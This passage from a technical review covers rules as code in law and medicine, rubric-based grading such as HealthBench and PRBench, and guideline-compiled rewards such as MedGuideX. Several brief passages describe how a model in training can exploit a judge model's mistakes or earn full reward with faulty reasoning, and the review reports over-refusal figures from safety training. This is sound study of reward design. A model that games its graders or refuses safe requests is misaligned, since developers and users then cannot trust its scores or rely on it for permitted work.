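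The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts for certain kinds of fraud, debts for child support or alimony, and some student debts, unless repaying the student debt would cause "undue hardship". A person can have several kinds of debt, and courts agree that each must be judged separately. This part of the task should have been easy, but only two of the 15 tools handled it correctly, one from each type of team.

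Some computer scientists thought the clauses were linked, and that people who had committed fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One said this "doesn't seem right" but thought it was what the text meant. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so they never told the user about student loan relief.

The law students' outlines and flowcharts often failed to specify what the tool should do for someone with more than one kind of debt, although the students gave their partners no wrong information when they discussed the law directly. The computer scientists followed these documents closely, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing the result.

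None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as an ambiguous legal phrase. Six asked users whether it applied to them, two took a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. All six mixed teams saw the difficulty. One told users to consult a lawyer, but the other five made the courts' tests stricter so that a computer could apply them. Several law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it.

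In those five teams, knowing the law did not prevent the distortion. The law students knew the courts were more generous, but chose a harsher test because it gave a clear cutoff. People who write training rewards have the same incentive to pick the threshold that is easiest to check.

Nevertheless, 84% of the computer scientists and 67% of the law students were confident enough in their tools to put them on a website that gives legal advice. When Escher and colleagues asked whether court clerks could use the tools to decide real cases, 79% of the computer scientists said yes, but none of the law students did. Many computer scientists believed they could not distort the statute's meaning if they repeated its words. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners, like the law students, refused to let their tools decide cases.

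These were small teams with a few hours and little experience. Escher and colleagues think their results apply best to legal hackathons and non-profit projects, and less well to companies that have refined their tax software over decades.

### The Houdini experiment

Cristani and colleagues concluded, much more favourably, that legal coding is a reliable process. They taught defeasible deontic logic to 30 people, 23 of them jurists, and kept the 14 who coded accurately. Each of the 14 coded seven passages of Italian criminal and private law. The researchers then ran the rules on test cases with Houdini, a program that draws conclusions from rules in this logic.

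A page of law took about two hours to code, with a range from 54 minutes to almost four hours. At the average speed, the Italian Criminal Code would take about 485 hours to code. The estimate rises to 2,813 hours when it includes finding and coding test cases and running the tests.

The average error rate was only 6%, but it would probably be higher in ordinary legal coding. The researchers had excluded more than half of the volunteers before the main experiment. Those who remained could exchange and correct their work before testing, and the same people coded both the laws and the test cases. Cristani and colleagues expect a higher error rate if different people do these two jobs.

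In the main example, a participant coded the Italian prison sentence for homicide as exactly 21 years, although the law sets 21 years as the minimum. A judge who thought a killing deserved 24 years could not express this in the code.

The test case for the homicide law concerns two brothers. Alberto has abused Mario for years, and the abuse worsens after Alberto falls ill and needs a wheelchair. Mario buys arsenic and poisons him. The law prescribes life imprisonment for a killing that involves poison or premeditation, so the program returns a life sentence for Mario. Whoever coded the case had already decided that buying arsenic and poisoning Alberto with it amounted to premeditation, and wrote that into the program as a rule.

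*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, reports that the participants disagreed about this case. One argued that years of abuse amounted to provocation, which is a mitigating circumstance. The later version omits the disagreement. The rules printed for the example do not mention provocation, so a computer could apply them perfectly without taking it into account.

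Cristani and colleagues also describe attempts to automate legal coding as disappointing so far. They did not test this, and language models have improved so quickly that their remark is weak evidence about current models. A model that translates a statute could still drop details, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the British cancer guidelines. The computer scientists in Escher's study trusted code that ran and repeated the words of the law, and a language model can easily produce code like that.

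### Robodebt

In the second half of the 2010s, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The scheme took people's annual income from tax records and, in many cases, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. But the law based payments on what people earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and require her to repay some of her benefits.

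The mistake was in the data binding, because the scheme used a correctly calculated average to represent what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The two amounts are the same for someone with a steady wage, but many people who move on and off benefits have irregular earnings.

Witt and colleagues report that the government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts under Robodebt, which led to a class-action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration". A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was neither fair nor legal. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation.

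Escher and colleagues cite assessments that blame Robodebt on officials' wish to be "tough on welfare" and cut spending. That wish may also have contributed to the lack of testing. Officials had received legal warnings and went ahead, so the problem was not that programmers misread a difficult statute, and a better programming language would not have stopped the scheme.

### The case for publishing the code

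Advocates of rules as code can cite Robodebt in support. Agencies and companies already interpret the law when they write software, but the public usually cannot see how. The OECD wants governments to publish coded rules, make each one traceable to the legal text, and document the decisions behind it. If the formula for averaging income had appeared next to the section of the law on fortnightly earnings, a welfare lawyer outside the government could have spotted the mismatch. The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

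*10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, a blog post, describes a group of advocates who accept that legislation is hard to translate into code, but think that trying, even unsuccessfully, will show where the problems are and perhaps help to fix bad laws. The British Nationality Act project found a problem of this kind, a gap in the Act's treatment of abandoned babies. The blog post also argues that governments should not adopt rules as code until someone has shown that it is better than the alternative.

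Publishing code is useful only if competent people check it, and most of Escher's participants missed serious errors in tools they had built themselves. An error in an official version would be easier to find and correct than errors spread across many private versions, but until it was corrected it would affect everyone who relied on the code. The OECD therefore says governments should be accountable for errors in their coded rules and people should be able to appeal.

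Developers who turn professional standards into training rewards could likewise publish each criterion next to the clause it represents and explain how they chose any threshold. A doctor who read the criterion for metformin could then see, for example, that "assess the benefits and risks" had become "halve the dose".

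## Expert rubrics as graders and rewards, 2022 to 2026

AI companies, not professions, wrote the first criteria that developers used to reward language models. The companies wanted to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers, and others later applied their methods to medicine, law and finance.

### Written principles and yes-or-no rules

Developers had been training chatbots on tens of thousands of human choices between pairs of answers, too many for anyone to read and summarize. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the human judgments about harm with about ten principles in plain English.

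Bai and colleagues used the principles twice. First, a model answered a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised its answer against a principle and rewrote it. The team trained the model on the rewritten answers. Second, the trained model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. The team trained a scorer on those choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward. They admitted that they had picked the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should rewrite them.

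A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted tighter control over OpenAI's models. They split a policy on unsafe requests into small propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A judge model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition was true, and the reward added these to an ordinary helpfulness score:

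$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Under the policy, some kinds of answer already ranked above others, for example a polite refusal above a preachy one. The team generated answers of each kind and used software to find weights $w_i$ that reproduced this ranking, so nobody had to pick them by hand.

In a blinded comparison by members of the team, a model trained on human safety ratings gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of the safe requests. The rule-trained model was safe 97.3% of the time and refused only 3% of safe requests. On an F1 score that combines the two measures, the rule-trained model got 97.1 and the model trained on human ratings got 91.7. The improvement over a model with no safety training, which scored 95.8, is modest, and only 70 of the test requests called for a refusal.

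Mu and colleagues warned that their method suits behaviour that is explicit and easy to judge, and would be harder to apply to something like a high-quality essay. Medical advice is more like an essay in this respect, and people who wanted to grade it mostly wrote a separate rubric for each question instead of using one list for all of them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, with the rubric adapted to a particular question.

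### How far physicians agree on HealthBench

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, which it released in 2025 to test models on health questions. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can gain points for useful statements and lose them for dangerous ones. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

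Physicians also graded some of the answers, so their verdicts can be compared with one another's and with the judge's. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts. Nearly every case had two graders, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Their agreement is weaker than this figure suggests, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people doing so at random would agree in about 65% of cases.

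HealthBench used a stricter measure, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation theme. HealthBench concludes that the judge agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

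That is less reassuring for a reward than for a test, because a single judge model applies the same quirks to every answer in training. If a hundred physicians graded the answers instead, their quirks would partly cancel out. The physicians' verdicts also cover only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, so they don't directly measure agreement on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

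Borgohain and Mariathas found that physician graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information that the user could have supplied. The graders disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the question involved only genuine medical uncertainty, about the same as the 13.2% where it involved no uncertainty.

One possible explanation is that criteria for uncertain questions often require only that the answer admit the uncertainty. Two doctors can agree that an answer weighs the benefits and risks of metformin but disagree about whether the patient should stop taking it. Their agreement on the criterion would then not reflect their disagreement about treatment, which matters most to the patient.

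Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation in verdicts depended on the particular combination of answer, criterion and physician, and neither the specialty nor the wording of the criterion accounted for much of it. Some of it may be inconsistency by individual physicians, but the amount is unknown because no physician graded the same case twice.

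The choice of judge also affects the grades. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that three strong models from different families varied in their verdicts on the same HealthBench answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared GPT-5.1 with a judge aligned to physicians' verdicts. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models in the comparison.

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group of answers, so a judge that is equally strict with every answer does little harm unless it is so strict that every answer fails.

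### PRBench and its lawyers and financiers

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is a similar test for law and finance. The lawyers among its 182 contributors had law degrees, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. They based their questions on their own work and on what clients ask them, and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. They had to assign each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before giving it a numerical weight.

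| | HealthBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 262 physicians | 182 lawyers and finance professionals |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 |
| Points per criterion | −10 to +10 | −10 to +10 |
| Experts' agreement with each other (macro F1) | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Judge's agreement with experts (macro F1) | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The PRBench figures come from 101 tasks on which two experts and several judge models graded the same answers. Akyürek and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, and OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.603 with the experts. The team chose o4-mini as the judge because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1, which did equally well.

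The criteria probably explain part of the difference from HealthBench. PRBench's graders used criteria written for each specific question. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information needed to apply it.

The experts did not always manage this. One sample question is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. One criterion awards 10 points only if the answer lists all four steps the writer had in mind, so an answer with three scores the same as an answer with none.

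Other experts then reviewed the criteria and judged 93.9% of them valid, but the review did not test whether these experts would have written the same criteria themselves. Agreement is much easier to reach when reviewing criteria than when writing them independently. The three people who separately coded Australia's Copyright Act produced rules that mostly did not match, but each might well have approved the others' rules on reading them.

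### Turning the rubric into a reward

Both benchmarks were built to grade finished models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, also at Scale AI, used rubrics to train one. They set four requirements for a good rubric:

- It reflects expert knowledge, either from human experts or from a good substitute, such as a high-quality reference answer.
- It covers several aspects of quality, including common mistakes.
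- It gives more weight to what matters more, so that facts count for more than style.
- A person or a judge model can check each criterion separately, without outside information or knowledge of the field.

The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave 0.9 to "pitfall" criteria, which are about avoiding common mistakes.

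Suppose the question is what to do about a patient who takes metformin and whose eGFR, the estimate of kidney function, has fallen to 38. A five-item rubric with these weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: calls for weighing benefits and risks | 1.0 | met | met | met |
| Essential: says to stop if eGFR falls below 30 | 1.0 | met | not met | met |
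| Important: suggests halving the dose | 0.7 | not met | met | met |
| Optional: explains lactic acidosis | 0.3 | met | met | met |
| Pitfall: avoids claiming that the FDA forbids metformin at 38 | 0.9 | met | met | not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.82** | **0.74** | **0.77** |

Answer A earns 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.2 of the available 3.9, which gives 0.82. It loses 0.7 points for recommending closer monitoring instead of a lower dose. Answer C makes a false claim about the drug's legal status but still scores higher than answer B, whose only fault is omitting a threshold this patient has not reached. In a weighted sum, enough correct statements can offset a wrong one unless the wrong one carries a very large weight.

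HealthBench and PRBench would write the last criterion as a fault that deducts points. This makes no difference in GRPO. The change would subtract 0.9 from every answer's total and divide the totals by 3.0 instead of 3.9, but GRPO cancels both effects by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation.

The wording of a rubric item has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns points. But their instructions to the model that wrote the rubrics ask for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a published example describes an answer that fails to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. If an item like that kept its wording and got a weight of +0.9, training would reward the model for leaving out the warning.

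The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then give answer C a low rating for its false claim, even if the rest of the answer is good. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, so a doctor who disagrees with the rating has no weight to correct.

### What the training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The team compared rubric rewards with rewards from a judge that rated each answer as a whole, without a rubric.

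The single rating based on a rubric did best overall. Its relative gains over rubric-free judging were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Its lead was small when the rubric-free judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as "concise" and "correct", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

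GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain on HealthBench may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because that test has fixed correct answers.

In a further experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. This let them compare rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a language model:

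| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores are too close for either rubric to be clearly better. Clinicians had vetted the reference answers from which the model wrote its rubrics, so the result doesn't show that physicians are unnecessary. Rubrics that the model wrote without those answers did about as well as a judge that had a reference answer and no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe even these weakest rubrics as significantly better than the reference answer alone, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

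The weights seem to have mattered little. In another comparison, a model trained without labels such as "essential" and "important" scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, which the team suggest is because a language model without experience of the field is bad at guessing which mistakes are common. Only restricting the rubrics to essential criteria lowered the score, to 34.9%. The weights partly express a profession's priorities, so the comparison is worth repeating with weights chosen by professionals.

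### Who wrote the criteria?

Rubrics differ widely in how well they can claim to represent a profession. Physicians, lawyers and finance professionals wrote the rubrics in HealthBench and PRBench from experience. The writers' qualifications and, in PRBench, a second expert's approval are good evidence that competent people consider a criterion reasonable. But they don't link the criterion to a published standard, so when a guideline changes, nobody can look up which criteria to revise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a critique of HealthBench by Mutisya and colleagues, who suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of guidelines with dated versions may also increase disagreement. Other projects take their rubrics from the text of guidelines.

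ClinAlign, a project on aligning medical models, builds its rubrics from principles that clinicians have stated. Readers can therefore check a principle with clinicians, and one principle can apply to many questions. The weak point is turning a principle into a criterion. Every doctor would accept "Adjust doses to kidney function," but that principle allows both halving a patient's metformin and stopping it.

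Language models generate the criteria in three other medical projects, Baichuan-M2, InfiMed-ORBIT and Health-SCORE, as they did in most of Gunjal's experiments. Baichuan-M2 reports that its criteria were 92.7% consistent with those of experts. However, GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and it counted two criteria as consistent if they concerned the same dimension of quality, whatever their wording. A criterion that rewards stopping metformin and one that rewards halving the dose could both come under medication safety and count as a match. The figure is evidence that the model that generated the criteria can identify the topics a doctor would grade, but it is little evidence that its criteria would reward the same answers as a doctor's.

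A rubric written from a reference answer depends on that answer. One of Gunjal's published examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends about 150, because doctors normally give only part of the correction at first. It cites "safe clinical guidelines" without naming one. The language model then made recommending about 150 units an essential criterion, with the highest weight. A doctor who reasoned the same way but began with a somewhat different partial dose could lose those points, and nothing in the rubric would help a reader find out whether the profession recommends a particular dose.

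### Criteria that anyone can check

Gunjal's fourth requirement is that a grader can check each criterion without knowing the field. This matters in practice because training needs many verdicts, and cheaper judge models have less domain knowledge. With a small Qwen model as the judge, adding a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, close to the result with much larger judges.

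The requirement moves the professional's work from grading answers to writing criteria. In one example from PRBench, a criterion deducts points if an answer discusses section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the case. A tax lawyer is needed to know that the section is irrelevant, but once she has written the criterion, anyone can check whether an answer discusses it.

Writing rubrics for individual cases avoids part of the problem that held up expert systems. The builders of MYCIN had to get specialists to state general rules, and the Dreyfus brothers thought that experts do not use any. A doctor who writes a rubric for one patient only has to recognise what a good answer to that case would contain, which experts do well. The training algorithm then has to find what the cases have in common. Some judgment that nobody has put into words can therefore get into a reward through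 examples.

An expert writing a rubric can only include criteria that a layperson could verify. She couldn't use "weighs the benefits and risks sensibly for this patient", because deciding what is sensible takes a doctor. She could replace it with "mentions the patient's age, drinking and liver function", which a judge can check easily, but an answer that mentions all three without taking them into account will also pass.

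Checking each criterion separately also misses how the parts of an answer fit together. For Boyd's patient with five diseases, the rubric writer could add a criterion that limits the number of medicines, but a judge with no medical knowledge would need a specific limit, and the right limit depends on the patient.

The rubric writer also has to foresee what a good answer might contain. Suppose an answer to the metformin question opens with a question about whether the patient was acutely ill on the day of the blood test, because the eGFR of 38 might be temporary. A doctor might think this the most useful part of the answer, but none of the five criteria covers it, so it adds nothing to the reward.

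## Clinical guidelines compiled into executable rewards, 2025 to 2026

A judge model has to apply a rubric, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training needs no judge if a clinical guideline runs as a program, because software can compute the recommended answer for any patient and compare it with the model's. Shen and colleagues trained a medical model, MedGuideX, this way in May 2026. But such a reward covers only the recommendations that are successfully converted into code.

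### From a recommendation to a training question

The MedGuideX pipeline turns each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a Python function, much like the metformin function at the start of this reference. That function has two inputs, the patient's eGFR and whether the patient already takes metformin.

Software then invents patients by choosing a value for every input, and runs the function on each one. For a patient on metformin with an eGFR of 28, the function returns "do not use", which becomes the correct answer to a training question. A language model also writes out the steps: the eGFR is 28, which is below 30, so the patient should not use the drug.

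Shen and colleagues chose patients partly at random, but required the questions to cover every condition in a tree and kept answers that called for no action from dominating. The model therefore trains on rare but dangerous cases that a sample of real records might lack. But these cases are far more common in its training than in a doctor's practice, so it might become too ready to intervene. The team did not test for this.

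Each function encodes one recommendation, so no question involves a patient like Boyd's, whose five diseases have conflicting guidelines. The questions also supply every fact the function needs, so training covers applying a rule to an eGFR of 28, but not finding the right eGFR in a long hospital record.

### Factual and counterfactual rewards

The pipeline produced 4,963 questions of this kind, which the team call factual. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format.

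The pipeline also produced 5,028 counterfactual questions. Each changes one fact about a patient, withholds another, and asks how the guideline's advice would change. For example, the model might be told that a patient has an eGFR of 38 and that the guideline's output is "do not start", but not whether the patient takes metformin. It then has to predict the output if the eGFR were 25 instead.

It must first work backwards. At an eGFR of 38, the function returns "do not start" only for someone who is not on metformin, so that must be the hidden fact. The model then keeps that fact, changes the eGFR to 25 and arrives at "do not use". The reward multiplies three checks:

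$$r = \mathbb{1}[\hat{h} = h] \times \mathbb{1}[f(x, \hat{h}) = y] \times \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}' = y']$$

Here $h$ is the hidden fact, $x$ is the original eGFR, $y$ is the original output and $y'$ is the output after the change. A hat marks the model's own version. Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so one false statement makes the whole reward 0. The full formula also includes any visible facts that stay the same, but this example has none.

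If the model's output includes the step that the patient does take metformin and then gives the correct final answer, "do not use", it still scores 0. The counterfactual reward can therefore detect a faulty step without a judge model.

The formula has two weaknesses. The middle check is redundant, because the correct hidden fact always reproduces the original output. Requiring the model to name that fact can also make a question impossible. Suppose the patient's original eGFR is 25. The output is "do not use" whether or not the patient takes metformin, so the model cannot infer which is true. If the question raises the eGFR to 38, the right answer is "do not start" or "assess benefits and risks", depending on that fact. This question would pass the pipeline's filter, which keeps cases where the output changes, and Shen and colleagues describe no check that the hidden fact can be worked out.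 The model could only guess, and training would reinforce guesses that happened to be correct.

The final version of MedGuideX did not use the counterfactual reward. The team compared several training schedules and got the best results from one with two stages. The model first learned to reproduce the written solutions to both factual and counterfactual questions through supervised fine-tuning. It then trained on only the factual questions with GRPO, generating 24 answers to each. The team suggest that factual questions worked better in the second stage because they are closer to the tests. Another reason could be that some counterfactual questions were impossible.

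MedGuideX therefore learned its reasoning by imitation. The reward checked that the model gave some reasoning before its answer, in the required format, and that the answer was right. It did not compare the model's steps with the path through the decision tree, although the team describes a consistent path as part of what the model should learn.

In one of the MedGuideX paper's examples of success, a woman's record notes a few inflammatory cells in the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye, and rules out inflammation in the anterior chamber, the space behind the cornea. MedGuideX gave the correct diagnosis, but its explanation described mild inflammation in the anterior chamber. A reward based only on the final answer would give this response full marks.

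### What the filters removed

Shen and colleagues published a count for each stage, so readers can estimate how much of a guideline isn't in a suitable form for a program.

| Stage | Number left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents collected | 37,970 | |
| Documents kept | 841 | 37,129 that came from outside the chosen US sources, were incomplete or were duplicates |
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 | |
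| Usable recommendations | 3,796 | 827 without a clear condition and action, and 127 near-duplicates |
| Valid decision trees | 2,800 | 996 that a language model rejected |
| Working functions | 2,793 | 7 that failed software checks |

The largest cut was based on country and version, and had little to do with whether a guideline could be written as code. The team kept only guidelines from the CDC and from US sources on PubMed, a database of medical papers, because recommendations differ between countries. Where several documents matched on details such as disease and patient group, the team kept only the latest version.

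The 827 candidates without a clear condition and action are the clearest example of candidates lost because of their form. They make up 18% of the candidates left after removing near-duplicates.

The 996 rejected trees are harder to interpret because the team reports only the total. An unclear condition may come from vague wording in the guideline, but a branch with no output or a variable the guideline does not support may be the converting model's mistake. If all 996 failures came from the guidelines' wording, form would account for 39% of the distinct candidates, so the true share is probably between 18% and 39%.

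The team divided each document into at most four chunks and took at most two recommendations from each chunk, so no guideline could contribute more than eight, and the average was between five and six. Some of the documents may be short, but the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute estimates that a guideline turns into tens or hundreds of separate rules. Many recommendations in the longer documents probably never became candidates, and the counts do not include this loss.

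The checks on the surviving functions were also entirely automatic. A language model compared each tree with the guideline, and software tested whether the function ran and agreed with the tree. If a tree contained the wrong threshold and the model missed it, the function would reproduce the error and pass. The team report no clinician review of the trees or functions. Clinicians did check every rule in the British cancer project that used Claude Opus 4.5, but there were only 96.

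### What MedGuideX learned

Shen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and tested it on four sets of medical questions. One set has multiple-choice exam questions, and the other three ask for a diagnosis from a case report or hospital record.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.29% |
| With retrieved guideline passages in the prompt | 54.12% |
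| With three worked examples in the prompt | 54.08% |
| After further training on raw guideline text | 48.45% |
| After the full MedGuideX training | 58.77% |

The four individual scores for MedGuideX actually average 58.85%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. A smaller 4-billion-parameter version improved from 51.27% to 55.18%. GPT-5.0, a much larger general model from 2025, scored 65.30%. When the team also rewarded the 9B model for following a guideline, as scored by a judge model, its average was lower, at 56.15%.

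Training on the raw text made the model worse, while training on questions made from similar text made it better. The model seems to have learned something from the questions that it did not learn from the prose, though the experiment does not isolate the contribution of the compiled functions. A fairer comparison would use questions that a language model wrote directly from the guidelines, without trees or code.

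Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on the case reports and 6.9 on the exam questions, but by only 3.6 and 3.0 on the two sets taken from hospital records. The team used the case reports and exam questions to choose their training schedule and the final version of the model, which may have favoured those two tests. The hospital records also require the model to find the relevant facts among many others, which its training questions did not require.

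All four tests measure whether the model gives the right answer or diagnosis, not whether it follows a guideline. The results are evidence that guideline questions can improve general medical ability, but they do not show how often MedGuideX would apply a particular recommendation correctly to a new patient.

In a separate study, two practising physicians compared explanations by MedGuideX and GPT-5.0 for 30 case reports that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians did not know which model had written which explanation. Each assessed 20 cases, ten of which they shared, so there were 40 judgments on each quality:

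| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5.0 better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear reasoning | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The physicians preferred MedGuideX in 58% of comparisons, or 76.9% if ties are excluded, which is the figure the team report. Its largest advantage was in completeness, which may partly reflect longer answers. In the three cases the team print in full, GPT-5.0 wrote a few sentences and MedGuideX wrote a long paragraph. The study included only cases with a correct diagnosis, so it did not test how persuasive MedGuideX's explanations are when it is wrong.

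### Sepsis scores taught by example

A program can also produce the reasoning that a model learns to imitate. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) used standard intensive care scores. The SOFA score rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 by how badly each is failing. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if the SOFA total rises by at least 2 points. SAPS-II adds points for age, illnesses and test results, then converts the total into a probability of dying in hospital.

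Software calculated the scores from real patient records and wrote out each calculation in sentences. Staniek and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15,000 of these worked examples, using only supervised training to teach it to reproduce the correct calculations. They did not test reinforcement learning, which would have used a reward to score the model's own attempts.

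They measured two kinds of correctness. A step has derivation correctness if it follows from the model's own previous figures, even when those figures are wrong. It has value correctness if the result matches the patient's actual measurements. The table compares the fine-tuned model with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters that had the rules and one worked example in its prompt:

| Task | Fine-tuned 8B model | Prompted 70B model |
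|---|---|---|
| Add up today's SOFA total from its own figures | 100% | 89.3% |
| Apply the SAPS-II formula to its own total | 100% | 8.3% |
| Match the patient's actual SOFA total today | 97.9% | 23.6% |
| Match the patient's actual SOFA total tomorrow | 20.3% | 17.6% |

The small model learned the rules almost perfectly. The team acknowledge that the comparison favours it, because it was given 15,000 examples and the larger model only one. But the larger model usually got the result wrong even though it was given the SAPS-II formula.

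Predicting tomorrow's score is hard for a different reason. An early warning of sepsis depends on measurements nobody has taken yet, so the model has to forecast them before applying the rule. Its best F1 score for predicting sepsis was 0.309, reached only with a separate forecasting model attached. XGBoost, a standard prediction method with no language model, scored between 0.300 and 0.332 on the same task. Staniek and colleagues therefore attribute the low score more to the difficulty of forecasting a day ahead than to the guideline-based method. Accuracy would be misleading here because only 7.3% of the cases were positive, so a program that always answered "no sepsis" would be right 92.7% of the time.

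An ordinary calculator can apply these rules exactly, but the team wants a language model that doctors can correct with exceptions for their own patients, for instance when a chronic illness changes what a score means. After fine-tuning on examples with exceptions, the model applied them almost perfectly, even to new diagnosis codes from a familiar class. However, no doctors made corrections in the study, and the researchers took the exceptions from medical papers or made them up.

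Staniek and colleagues excluded guidelines that rest on "clinical judgment, imaging, or symptom descriptions" because software could not check the reasoning. They left the diagnostic criteria for mental disorders to future work. Their near-perfect scores therefore apply to guidelines that were already written almost like programs.

### Guidelines as trees

Many cancer guidelines come as flowcharts, which look easier to convert than prose. In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a test from the flowcharts of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Medical experts chose 17 common cancers, and the team kept 55 decision trees after excluding any with loops or ambiguous endpoints.

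A loop in a flowchart often represents routine care, such as giving a treatment, checking the tumour and repeating the treatment if it is working. A simple tree cannot represent a repeating cycle, although the older guideline language Asbru could. Excluding the loops made the questions easier to mark but removed some of the decisions doctors make over time.

Language models wrote 16,000 patient descriptions to fit paths through the trees, each followed by a question about the next step. Six medical experts rated 500 of the questions, a model trained on their ratings scored the rest, and 7,747 questions passed the quality filters. The filters may have missed some poor questions. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the question is which consolidation therapy is appropriate, and the patient description already contains the correct answer, a plan to begin arsenic trioxide.

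GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models tested, and models specialised for medicine did worse than expected. All of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the results on how to give a model access to a guideline. Putting the relevant tree in the prompt raised the medical model Meditron-70B from 23.0% to 46.2% on an accuracy score that gives more weight to questions with more options. Further training on the trees brought most models only marginal gains, although the smaller Meditron-7B nearly doubled its score.

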